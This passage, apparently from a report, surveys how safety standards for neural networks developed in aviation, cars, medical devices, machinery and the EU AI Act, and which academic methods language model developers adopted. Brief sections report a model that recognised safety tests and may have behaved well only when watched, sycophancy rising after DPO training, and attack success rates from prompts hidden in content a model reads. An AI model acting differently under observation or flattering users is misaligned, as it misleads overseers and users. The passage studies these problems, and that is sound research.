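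The proposal is a general framework. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is supposed to connect it to the existing rules for each part of aviation. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the comment period for the first proposal had closed in March, that EASA had not yet answered the comments and that the second proposal was still to come. EASA had extended its informal guidance in June to reinforcement learning and Level 3, which covers advanced automation. Until the formal rules exist, EASA can set special conditions for individual projects.

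### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA prefers to learn from applications before it writes general rules. Its 2024 roadmap recommends starting with narrow, low-risk uses and models that no longer learn. If the existing rules don't fit, the FAA and the company agree on what evidence will be enough and record it in an issue paper, a document specific to that case.

Collins Aerospace used this route for a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. A small neural network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing. Collins chose the function partly because it is Level D and the pilot makes the decision. The company gave the FAA a description of the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out how such evidence can satisfy its requirements. It did not relax the rules for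 the network, even though the network was only a component.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, see this as a demonstration that authorities can approve machine learning under existing procedures. That claim goes a little further than their evidence, because the FAA took the important step of approving a way to show compliance, but they don't report that it approved a finished product. Still, the case is evidence that companies can make some progress before a new standard appears. Advisers to the FAA (2023) nevertheless reported that industry was reluctant to put machine learning into new products because it was uncertain about approval. A company can work out the rules with the authority for one small function, but doing this for every product would be expensive, and a smaller company might not try.

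The FAA also has doubts about the draft standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it objects to the emphasis on how developers make a network and would rather evaluate the network that goes on the aircraft. It wants requirements and evidence for six characteristics:

- how closely the network's output matches the expected output;
- its behaviour inside and outside the intended operating conditions;
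- the expected error of its predictions;
- the statistical confidence in its output;
- how much the output changes when an input changes;
- whether the data cover all valid inputs.

This approach may suit academic methods better than a focus on process. A verifier can bound how much an output changes, and a detector for unfamiliar inputs addresses behaviour outside the operating conditions, but neither helps much to show that a company managed its data properly.

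The FAA has also paid for research on a different kind of argument, called Overarching Properties, which Paul, Prince and colleagues applied to a hypothetical AI system that lines up an aircraft with the runway. The developer argues that the specified behaviour is what people need, that the product behaves as specified, and that anything extra in the product is harmless. The third claim replaces tracing and coverage, which are used for ordinary code, and doesn't require each weight to have a purpose. This doesn't make the argument any easier to prove. Another government-hosted report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still describes uncertainty about how to approve such systems with confidence.

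Aircraft makers sell in both Europe and the United States, so a company may have to produce process evidence for EASA and measurements of the finished network for the FAA. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that this duplicated work could make machine learning too expensive to use at all. They want the two agencies to endorse a common standard, as the agencies did with DO-178C, and to run joint pilot projects.

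### What the joint projects proved

EASA developed much of learning assurance with Daedalean, a Swiss company that makes flight software. Their first project ran from July 2019 to March 2020. It used a landing guidance system as its example and produced the W-shaped process. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the next project, which ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and used a camera system that detects other aircraft. The project examined how to move a network to an aircraft's computer without losing performance, how to explain its outputs and how to detect unfamiliar inputs.

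These projects produced a method of working and a list of open problems. They did not aim to approve a product, and the report includes a disclaimer that it creates no expectation of approval. But they influenced the rules, since EASA used the W-shaped process in its guidance. The FAA also worked with Daedalean on research that included flight tests of a landing guidance system, according to Aviation Week's *FAA, Daedalean Study Machine-Learning In Avionics*.

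EASA's ForMuLA project with Collins Aerospace was closer to academic verification. It examined where mathematical proofs could serve as evidence for learning assurance, using a network that estimates how long a mechanical part will last. Two of the properties it considered were that a small disturbance in the sensor readings changes the estimate only slightly, and that the estimate moves in the right direction as the readings change. These are useful requirements that an engineer can write down, and verifiers can handle networks of this size. Proving them would support part of an application for approval, but the developer would still need evidence about the data, the aircraft's computer and the accuracy of the estimates.

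Collins also worked on a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. According to slides by Cofer (2023), the Marabou verifier showed that the network always turned its aircraft away, as intended, when two aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart. But the network did not turn away when another aircraft was approaching and had reached the minimum distance, so the researchers had to ask how to improve the training. Marabou was useful to a company before any authority was prepared to give credit for its proofs.

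None of this work seems to have led to a product being approved based on a proof about a neural network. Approvals based on other evidence have also taken longer than people expected. Daedalean and the avionics maker Avidyne have developed PilotEye, which uses a network to recognise objects around the aircraft. Warwick's *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* reported that Daedalean expected approval by early 2025 at the latest. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reported that, according to the agency's AI programme manager, a traffic detection system might follow early in 2026. None of these approvals appears to have been announced.

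## Cars, medical devices, machinery and the European AI Act

Aircraft makers have mostly had to wait for approval rules before putting neural networks into service, but makers of cars and medical devices have sold products with learned components for years. Their experience is therefore a useful test of the claim that missing standards keep safety methods out of use.

### Four standards for cars

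In the United States, no authority approves a car before sale. The manufacturer declares that the car meets the federal safety standards, which don't set a minimum score for recognising pedestrians. The industry's own standards are voluntary, though a carmaker that ignored them might struggle to defend itself in court.

The oldest of them, ISO 26262, dates from 2011 and covers harm from malfunctioning electronics. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4) and controllability (1 to 3). A controllability rating of 3 means that few drivers could prevent the harm. The sum of the three ratings determines the hazard's Automotive Safety Integrity Level. A sum of 7 gives Level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality control.

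Suppose a fault makes a car brake hard on a motorway for no reason. If the engineers rate it 3 for severity, 4 for exposure and 3 for controllability, the total is 10, which is Level D. Dangerous random hardware failures must then stay below one per 100 million hours, and the engineers must measure structural coverage, as in aviation. ISO 26262 also recommends formal verification at Levels C and D, but less strongly than other checks, so a supplier can comply without using it.

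A pedestrian detector can be dangerous without malfunctioning. If the camera, chip and code all work as designed but the network misses somebody in a dark coat, there is no fault of the kind ISO 26262 covers. ISO 21448, a full standard since 2022, addresses this problem. It sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. If testers find that a low sun on a wet road hides pedestrians from the camera, that hazard becomes known, and the engineers can add a radar or stop the function from working in those conditions. They also have to search for unknown hazards, usually by driving and simulation, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company has to choose and justify its own limit for that risk.

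ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI. A developer has to write safety requirements for the learned component, manage its training data and argue from evidence that the component meets the requirements. A robustness certificate or a detector for unfamiliar inputs could be part of that evidence, but the document requires neither and sets no minimum accuracy.

UL 4600, a 2020 American standard for vehicles without a human driver, is organised around a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The standard gives the company a long list of topics to address and mistakes to avoid, and the company chooses its own measures of safety.

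Borg, Englund and colleagues reviewed the research on testing and verifying learned systems for *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), when two of these documents didn't exist and ISO 21448 was unfinished. They also held workshops with automotive experts in Sweden, who confirmed that ISO 26262 largely conflicts with the nature of deep neural networks. The researchers recommended learning from aerospace, testing whole systems in simulation and enclosing the network in a "safety cage", much like the runtime monitors aircraft engineers use.

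Some of the same researchers later tried to show what an acceptable argument would look like. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete safety case for the learned part of a pedestrian emergency brake, including a detector for unfamiliar inputs. They made the case public so that others could reuse it, but the brake ran only in a simulator, under deliberately narrow conditions. The researchers found that the available guidance was general and that developers had to work out the details for each product, which is a lot of work for a supplier with a dozen products.

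### What Waymo publishes

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, bases its public argument for safety mainly on crash statistics. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's cars with human drivers in the same areas. They reported that the cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. Waymo also updates such comparisons on a public web page.

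This is better evidence than a score on a set of photographs, because it covers the whole car on real roads, including whatever the engineers forgot to specify. But Waymo's employees did the analysis, and the figures for human drivers need correcting because people don't report every minor crash. Deaths are also too rare for a firm comparison. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo's paper covers about a fifth of that distance.

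An average can also hide a specific fault. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had illegally driven past stopped school buses, a fault that did not show up in the crash figures. Someone could have written the rule "stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing" in advance, but proving that the car obeys it would still require defining a school bus in terms of pixels.

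Crash statistics come too late to help decide whether to release a new software version, because they describe versions already used on the road. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), by Waymo's Favarò and colleagues, proposes criteria for that decision and a procedure for deciding who approves a release. The approach allows academic methods, but none of the public evidence depends on a formal proof about a neural network.

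### Medical devices and approval of updates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks medical devices before sale, and by early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,000 that use AI. The agency judges a device mainly by its performance on patients' data, usually measured by sensitivity (the share of sick people the device correctly identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears).

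*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial of IDx-DR, a system that looks for eye disease in people with diabetes. Before the trial, which enrolled 900 people at ten clinics, the researchers set targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The system reached 87.2% and 90.7%, and the FDA authorised it. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true value could have been below the target. Still, the targets specified in advance what the system had to achieve, which none of the car standards does.

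Many devices came to market with weaker evidence. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, examined public summaries for 130 devices authorised between 2015 and 2020. Developers had tested 126 of the devices only on existing data, and the summaries for 93 did not report testing at more than one site. A network can score well at one hospital because it has learned something about that hospital's scanners, and testing only at that hospital wouldn't reveal this.

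Formal proofs take a lot of work to maintain when a model is retrained. Under a 2022 law, the FDA deals with retraining by letting a company submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its device. The plan describes the changes the company intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission.

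Suppose a company sells a network that detects bleeding on brain scans and wants to retrain it for new scanners. Its plan might allow a release if the new version finds at least 92% of bleeds and wrongly flags no more than 10% of healthy scans. The FDA approves this test in advance, and each new set of weights has to pass it. The company would still need new permission to make the network look for tumours.

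The arrangement is only as good as the test. If a slightly inferior network has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and a company tries 20 such networks on independent test sets, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Reusing one test set creates a different problem, because engineers can gradually fit the network to it. The company therefore needs to limit how many times it tests the network on that set and keep the test data away from the people who train the network. A robustness certificate would not solve either problem. It would be most useful if the plan required the network's output to stay stable under a measured amount of scanner noise.

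### Machinery and functional safety

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety electronics in industry, and ISO 26262 developed from it. IEC 61508 has Safety Integrity Levels from 1 to 4. For a function that works continuously, Level 3 means fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. The standard's tables rate software techniques for each level, and they list artificial intelligence for correcting faults as "not recommended" from Level 2 upwards. This entry long predates today's neural networks and covers only one use of AI, and a developer may depart from it with a good enough reason, but it gives an assessor an easy reason to refuse approval.

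ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, classifies uses of AI by their effect on safety, and AI technology by how well existing standards can handle it. Class I technology can meet the existing standards. Class II technology can't fully meet them, but developers can identify other properties and methods that reduce the risk enough. For Class III technology, developers can't identify such properties and methods.

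A conventional laser scanner can stop a robot arm when a person comes near. If a network plans the arm's movements, it isn't part of the safety function, but it may bring the arm close to people more often, so the scanner has to stop it more often. A network that replaces the scanner becomes the safety function, and the developer has to show that it almost never misses anybody. A company can get much of the benefit of AI by using a network to plan movements and keeping the conventional scanner, so that it doesn't have to justify a network as the safety function.

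A technical report can only provide information. The planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, so it can contain requirements for assessors to check against. Portail Qualité, the Luxembourg government's standards portal, still listed the series as under development in July 2026 (*AI ACT and Standardization*, 2026).

### A standard for proofs without a pass mark

One published standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), deals directly with neural network verification. A draft was available for comment through BSI's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2022). The standard explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving robustness properties. These include whether an answer stays the same within a region of inputs, how much an output changes when an input changes, and whether a network-controlled system can reach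 a given state.

It belongs to a series. The first part, available in Europe as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), gives background on existing methods. The third part, ISO/IEC's draft *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, covers statistical methods, which can explore a wide range of inputs and support other kinds of assessment.

ISO/IEC 24029-2 sets no minimum for the size of the change a network must withstand or for the share of inputs that need a proof. One company could prove that its network withstands a change of one brightness level on half its test photographs, and another could prove the same for eight levels on 90% of them. Both could follow the standard without learning from it whether their products were good enough.

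People who call for "a standard" may want an agreed vocabulary, a method for producing evidence, or an acceptance limit so they know when to stop. The documents in this area provide a good deal of vocabulary and method but hardly any acceptance limits.

| Document or decision | Vocabulary | Method | Acceptance limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | terms for AI in general | none | none |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | classes of AI use and technology | examples | none |
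| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | robustness properties | formal proof | the user chooses |
| ISO 26262 | safety levels | design, review and tests | hardware failure rates, but not a network's errors |
| ISO 21448 | known and unknown hazards | analysis, driving and simulation | the company chooses |
| IDx-DR trial | sensitivity and specificity | trial with patients | 85% and 82.5% |

The eye-disease trial could set numerical limits because it concerned one product, one disease and one group of patients. A committee writing a standard for every neural network in every industry can't sensibly choose such numbers. A change of eight brightness levels might be trivial for a parking camera but hide a small tumour on a scan. This is a good reason to leave limits out of general standards, but somebody still has to set them for each type of product. Until somebody does, an assessor can check that a company has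 carried out a proof properly but can't say whether the result is sufficient.

### Europe's late standards

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, comes closer than most laws to requiring the kind of safety work that academics have published. It imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and some regulated products. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and it lists adversarial examples among the weaknesses that developers must address where appropriate.

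The law leaves the details to harmonised standards. According to the European Commission, a system that complies with such a standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal. An authority that disagrees then has to prove that the system doesn't meet the requirement. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

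Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, took on writing the standards through a joint committee called JTC 21. According to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation by the committee's secretariat, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. In the second quarter of 2025, it issued a new request and moved the deadline to August 2026, when the high-risk duties were due to begin. Even if the committee had met that deadline, companies would have had almost no time to use the standards before the duties began.

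The secretariat blamed the technical difficulty of the subject, the need for consensus and the large number of experts who had never drafted a standard. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes hundreds of participants from 35 countries and heated disputes about working methods and rules for participation.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* sets out emergency measures that the two organisations adopted in October 2025. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts before the working groups gave final comments. Each draft would still go to a public enquiry, in which national members and others comment. But if the result was positive, the organisations would skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version. They hoped to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. The law firm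 CMS reports that several members of the committee warned that the measures could damage consensus and have serious unintended consequences. At a committee meeting that November, the Commission again stressed the urgency of the standards, which CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* calls long overdue.

The table gives the latest known stage of each key document.

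| Subject | Document | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | published July 2026, cited in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | public enquiry, which closes in Germany on 11 November 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | enquiry began 7 May 2026, publication planned for 12 January 2027 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | enquiry began 28 May 2026, publication planned for 30 May 2027 |
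| Transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-2 and -3 | in development in July 2026 |
| Bias, datasets and conformity assessment | prEN 18283, 18284 and 18285 | in development in July 2026 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | project opened 4 August 2026 |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | project opened 4 August 2026 |

EN 18286, the only finished standard in the table, covers how a company organises its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything", and it does give companies a clearer way to meet Article 17, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, records the standard's citation in the Official Journal. But the October 2025 draft, previewed in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), devotes only about one of its more than 50 pages to verification and validation. A company could probably follow it closely without using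 any of the methods academics have developed for neural networks.

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard, *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to enquiry in May, and the German enquiry, listed in DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), began in September. According to the summary in DIN's listing, developers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Europe's main standard on AI risk will therefore also let companies set the limit themselves.

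CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) covers the cybersecurity draft, and CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) covers the logging draft. The logging draft reached its enquiry more than 15 months after its due date. Its publication is planned for May 2027, so the emergency measures will not deliver everything by the end of 2026.

Robustness has the largest body of academic methods, but its standard is among the furthest behind. In May 2025, DIN listed a single project on robustness and accuracy. The two now have separate projects, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives August 2026 as the start date for robustness. The committee may be able to reuse earlier text, but the quality management standard took about a year to get from enquiry to the Official Journal. At that speed, a robustness draft would have to reach enquiry by early December 2026 to be in force when the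 first high-risk duties begin a year later.

### The Omnibus and the case against delay

Lawmakers postponed those duties in July 2026, when they amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The regulation's stated reasons are that standards and guidance were late and national authorities were slow to be set up, which would have made compliance much more expensive.

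Under the Commission's first proposal, these dates were the latest possible, and the duties could begin earlier if standards and other support were ready. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* (2026) reports that Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates to make planning easier. Fixed dates also give companies less to gain from further delays to the standards, since the duties will begin whether or not the committee has finished.

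ANEC, which represents consumers in European standards work, had argued against any postponement. In its reply to the Commission, ANEC (2025) pointed out that harmonised standards are voluntary and so can't be a precondition for legal duties. It added that companies already know the Act's principles and are used to working while standards develop, and that consumers face risks now. ANEC had taken part in the committee's work, and it attributed the delays to poor management and "obfuscation" as well as technical difficulty. If ANEC is right, postponing the law rewards some of the people who delayed the standards.

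ANEC's argument is convincing for duties that a company can understand without further guidance, such as keeping logs, documenting training data and naming someone to oversee the system. It is less convincing for robustness. A company told to achieve "an appropriate level" of robustness can't tell whether its network should withstand changes of one brightness level or eight, or whether the regulator cares about brightness at all. It could still define the conditions of use, test the network under those conditions and record the results. Lawmakers could have kept the original date for the clearer duties and postponed the rest.

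The Omnibus also affects which sectors the AI Act covers. Cars and aircraft already came mostly under their own laws, and the Act's requirements must be taken into account when those laws change. Machinery now joins them, and the Commission has to add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act. Medical devices stay directly under the Act, but the Commission can limit the Act's duties where medical law gives the same protection.

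Systems already on the market get a further exemption. If a company has sold at least one unit of a model before the duties begin, it may keep selling identical units without meeting those duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The regulation's explanation is unclear on whether retraining counts as a significant change. A company might therefore put off a safety improvement to avoid losing the exemption.

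Some standards may still not be ready by the new dates. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that the Commission planned non-binding guidelines in case standards were missing in 2027. The Commission could also adopt binding "common specifications", but it preferred the guidelines.

### Whether missing standards block adoption

A lack of standards hasn't stopped companies from selling learned systems. The FDA had authorised hundreds of AI devices, and Waymo had carried passengers without a driver for years, before ISO/PAS 8800 appeared. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) reports interviews with staff at 23 European organisations, which were also developing AI applications before the AI Act's standards existed. Aviation looks different because approval has to come first.

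The claim is more plausible for safety methods than for products. A company that can sell a car or a scanner without a robustness certificate has little reason to pay for one, but a standard could give it a reason. ISO/IEC 24029-2, a standard for robustness proofs, has been available since 2023, and there is no public sign that many companies have adopted the proofs because of it. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because the standard is voluntary and doesn't set a result that companies have to reach, so it gives them little added reason to use the proofs. The AI Act will be a better test if its robustness standard requires specific evidence.

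Standards committees have reasons to wait too. In its revised request, the European Commission asks for standards that reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art". A method that almost no company uses will have trouble meeting that description. Companies, in turn, hesitate to pay for methods that no standard recognises, so these methods stay in universities even though both sides are behaving sensibly.

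Regulators can break this cycle with a single product. In the eye-disease trial, a company and the FDA needed to set a limit for only one use, and no committee had to agree on a rule for all of medicine. Similar decisions about a few small networks, such as those that predict the wear of aircraft parts, could give a committee the experience it lacks. This approach is slow, and it favours companies that can afford to go first.

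Writing detailed standards sooner risks requiring methods that turn out not to work. If a committee had required one of the defences against adversarial examples that researchers praised in 2018 and broke soon afterwards, companies would have paid for it and lost accuracy. Some might have had to keep using it until the standard was next revised. The AI Act's presumption of conformity would also have protected these companies, since an authority would have had to show that a product was unsafe despite passing the official test.

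The emergency procedure slightly increases this danger, because a weak test can still be published after a reviewer points it out during the enquiry, with the correction left for the next version. A standard that requires only a careful process is less likely to become outdated, but it is also the easiest kind to satisfy without proving anything about the network.

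## What language model developers took from academic research

In the United States and the European Union, no authority has to approve a language model before a company releases it. Developers choose their own safety methods, so they can use one before the relevant standard is finished. They now use some academic methods routinely, but almost never use others.

### Direct preference optimisation

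A new language model can only continue a text, so developers train it further to give answers that people like. The established method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Delaney, Guest and Williams note in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) that RLHF began as a safety technique. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

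*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) described reinforcement learning from human feedback as complex and often unstable. Developers who use it have to train several networks and keep generating new text throughout training. The Stanford researchers found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning.

Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) the same probability before preference training. Let r(x, y) be the reward and β the strength of the penalty. The best possible result of the reinforcement learning is

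π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating Z(x) would mean adding up a term for every possible answer, which is far too expensive. But the formula can be rearranged to give the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x).

A common model of human choice says that people prefer answer y_w to answer y_l with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. What remains is a loss, a measure of error that training tries to reduce:

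loss = −log σ(β · log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β · log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

Every term in the formula for direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a probability that the language model can compute. DPO therefore needs only a collection of compared answers and an ordinary training run.

Training starts with a copy of the original model, so both logarithms are zero and the predicted chance that people prefer y_w is 50%. With β = 0.1, the prediction reaches 90% once training has multiplied the ratio of y_w's probability to the other answer's by about 3.5 billion. Models build answers from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so if each answer has 100 tokens, it is enough to make each token of the preferred answer about 12% more likely and each token of the other about 10% less likely. A comparison has less effect on training as the model gets better at predicting which answer people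 prefer. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, direct preference optimization (DPO) did at least as well as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at controlling the sentiment of a text, summarising and answering single questions. Meta adopted DPO about a year later. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta also tried PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, and found that DPO needed less computing for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions.

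Meta could decide to use DPO without anyone's permission or a new kind of evidence, because it already collected comparisons between answers and had tests for comparing the resulting models. It still trained a reward model, which it used to select good answers for an earlier stage of training. DPO's loss can fall even when the preferred answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answers' likelihood falls further, so Meta changed DPO to prevent this.

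The French company Mistral changed DPO further. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), its models generate two new answers to each prompt during training, and a reward model estimates which one people would prefer. An answer that gets stuck in a loop automatically loses. Mistral found that this worked significantly better than ordinary DPO, although it brings back the reward model and the generation of answers during training, both of which DPO was supposed to remove. *WildTrace* (2026) still lists DPO as one of three main methods for training a model after its initial training.

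DPO's success is less clearly a success for safety research, because the method trains a model toward whatever the comparisons favor. *Olmo 3* (2025), for example, describes using it to improve a model's abilities. The developers had found that imitating a stronger model's answers no longer helped and even made their model worse, so they paired those answers with much weaker ones and trained the model on the contrast.

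DPO has roots in safety research, but training with it can make a model less honest. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the next stage of training. Much of the DPO data consisted of 125,000 pairs in which the preferred answer came from a large model and the rejected one from a small model. Training only on these pairs led to more sycophancy than training only on pairs that another language model had judged.

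### Adversarial training and robustness certificates

Developers also use adversarial training on language models, though in a different form from the one Mądry and colleagues used on photographs. They write or generate prompts that lead a model to produce something harmful, then train it to refuse. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, call this an important approach to preventing misuse. They also report that, although attacks hidden in material a model reads have become less successful, attackers who get ten attempts still succeed about half the time.

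A robustness certificate is supposed to remove this uncertainty, but there is no well-known case of a company releasing a commercial language model with one. The reason is that even a short question can be worded in a huge number of ways. If each word in a 20-word question can stay the same or change to one of four synonyms, there are about 95 trillion versions. A proof that covered them all would still leave out questions with a different sentence structure.

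Randomized smoothing avoids checking every version, but it was designed for networks that choose from a fixed list of labels. A language model can refuse a request in thousands of ways, so the developer would need another network to classify each answer as a refusal or not. Certifying one prompt would also require 50 million tokens of output, assuming 500-token answers and as many noisy copies as Cohen and colleagues used for each image.

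The table compares the two methods at each step between paper and product.

| Step | DPO | Robustness certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Problem it addresses | answers that people dislike | answers that change when the prompt changes slightly |
| Fit with the model | works on models that write text | easiest for models that choose a label |
| Cost | less computing than reinforcement learning | many runs for every prompt |
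| Evidence it yields | better scores on tests the developer already uses | a distance that no customer or regulator asks for |
| Upkeep | part of the normal training of each model | a new set of certificates for each model |

Unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, has had a more uncertain reception. Companies are interested in it because European privacy law can require them to delete personal data, and a Google DeepMind competition for new techniques attracted more than a thousand teams. But Bengio and colleagues report that people can often restore the removed knowledge with little effort, at least in models that anyone can download. Leaving the dangerous material out of the training data seems to work better, although developers can't be sure of finding all of it.

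### Academic tests in system cards

Developers adopt tests from universities more readily than methods that provide guarantees. The 2025 system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 included results from BBQ, a set of questions from New York University researchers that tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes. Anthropic also published results from a test based on a public competition in which participants found more than 60,000 successful attacks on AI agents.

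Many of the academic tests in system cards measure ability rather than safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes MMMU-Pro, which asks university-level questions about images, and OSWorld-Verified, which gives a model tasks to do on a computer. Both are based on tests built largely by university researchers. Customers compare such scores when choosing a model, so developers have a commercial reason to report them.

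Published tests are easy to adopt because a developer can run one without changing the model, delaying its release, or committing to act on a bad score. A test's appearance in a system card is therefore weaker evidence of academic influence than a change to the training procedure or the test's use in deciding whether a model is safe to release. The developers interviewed by Li and colleagues relied on their own tests for that decision.

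### Interpretability before a release

Anthropic first included mechanistic interpretability in the safety tests for a new model in September 2025, when it released Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model sometimes wrote that it seemed to be in a test. It may have behaved well only because it recognised the tests, in which case the results would be a poor guide to its behaviour with customers.

The researchers looked for patterns of activity inside the network that were associated with recognising that a situation was artificial. They suppressed these patterns and repeated some of the tests. Bad behaviour sometimes increased, but it stayed rare compared with earlier models unless they suppressed the patterns very strongly.

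This experiment came closer to a real safety decision than the one with wolves and huskies, because nobody had planted the problem. But the researchers already knew what to look for from the model's own remarks, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have found the problem with interpretability alone.

The results also had limited influence on the decision to release the model. They helped Anthropic interpret its ordinary tests, but the company had not agreed on a result that would count as failing. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it said it had experimented with new interpretability methods, which were still unsettled.

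Companies also did much of the interpretability research themselves, rather than simply borrowing it from universities. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 company safety papers, 19 of which were about mechanistic interpretability. They suggest that academics are well placed to contribute, because a researcher can improve the techniques without having the largest models.

### Which safety research companies publish

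Delaney and colleagues wanted to help governments and donors avoid paying for research that companies would do anyway. They collected safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned each to the area it fitted best. They also considered whether research in each area would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful.

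| Area | Papers | Expected change in company research |
|---|---|---|
| Better human feedback | 31 | little decline |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | little decline |
| Robustness | 10 | little decline |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 9 | little decline |
| Power-seeking | 3 | some growth |
| Honesty | 3 | some growth |
| Unlearning | 2 | some growth |
| Safety by design | 2 | continued neglect |
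| Deliberately flawed models | 1 | continued neglect |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 | continued neglect |
| Control of untrusted models | 0 | some growth |

The companies' incentives explain the top row well. Training on human feedback makes a chatbot less likely to insult a customer and more likely to answer the question, so a company with no interest in safety would still pay for it.

They expected companies to neglect three areas:

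- Safety by design covers attempts to build AI in a way that makes it safe from the start, for example with formal proofs. It offers little benefit to current products, and the resulting systems may be less capable.
- Deliberately flawed models, which researchers call "model organisms", let people study a problem such as deception before it appears by itself. A company that publishes such work may alarm the public, encourage regulation or create evidence for a future lawsuit.
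- When several companies' systems interact and cause harm, it may be unclear who is responsible, so each company has less reason to study the problem.

The count covers only published papers, and the search depended partly on words in their titles. It missed relevant work by DeepMind on cooperation between AI systems because the papers didn't meet the criteria. The smaller areas have so few papers that one active team could substantially change their totals within a year.

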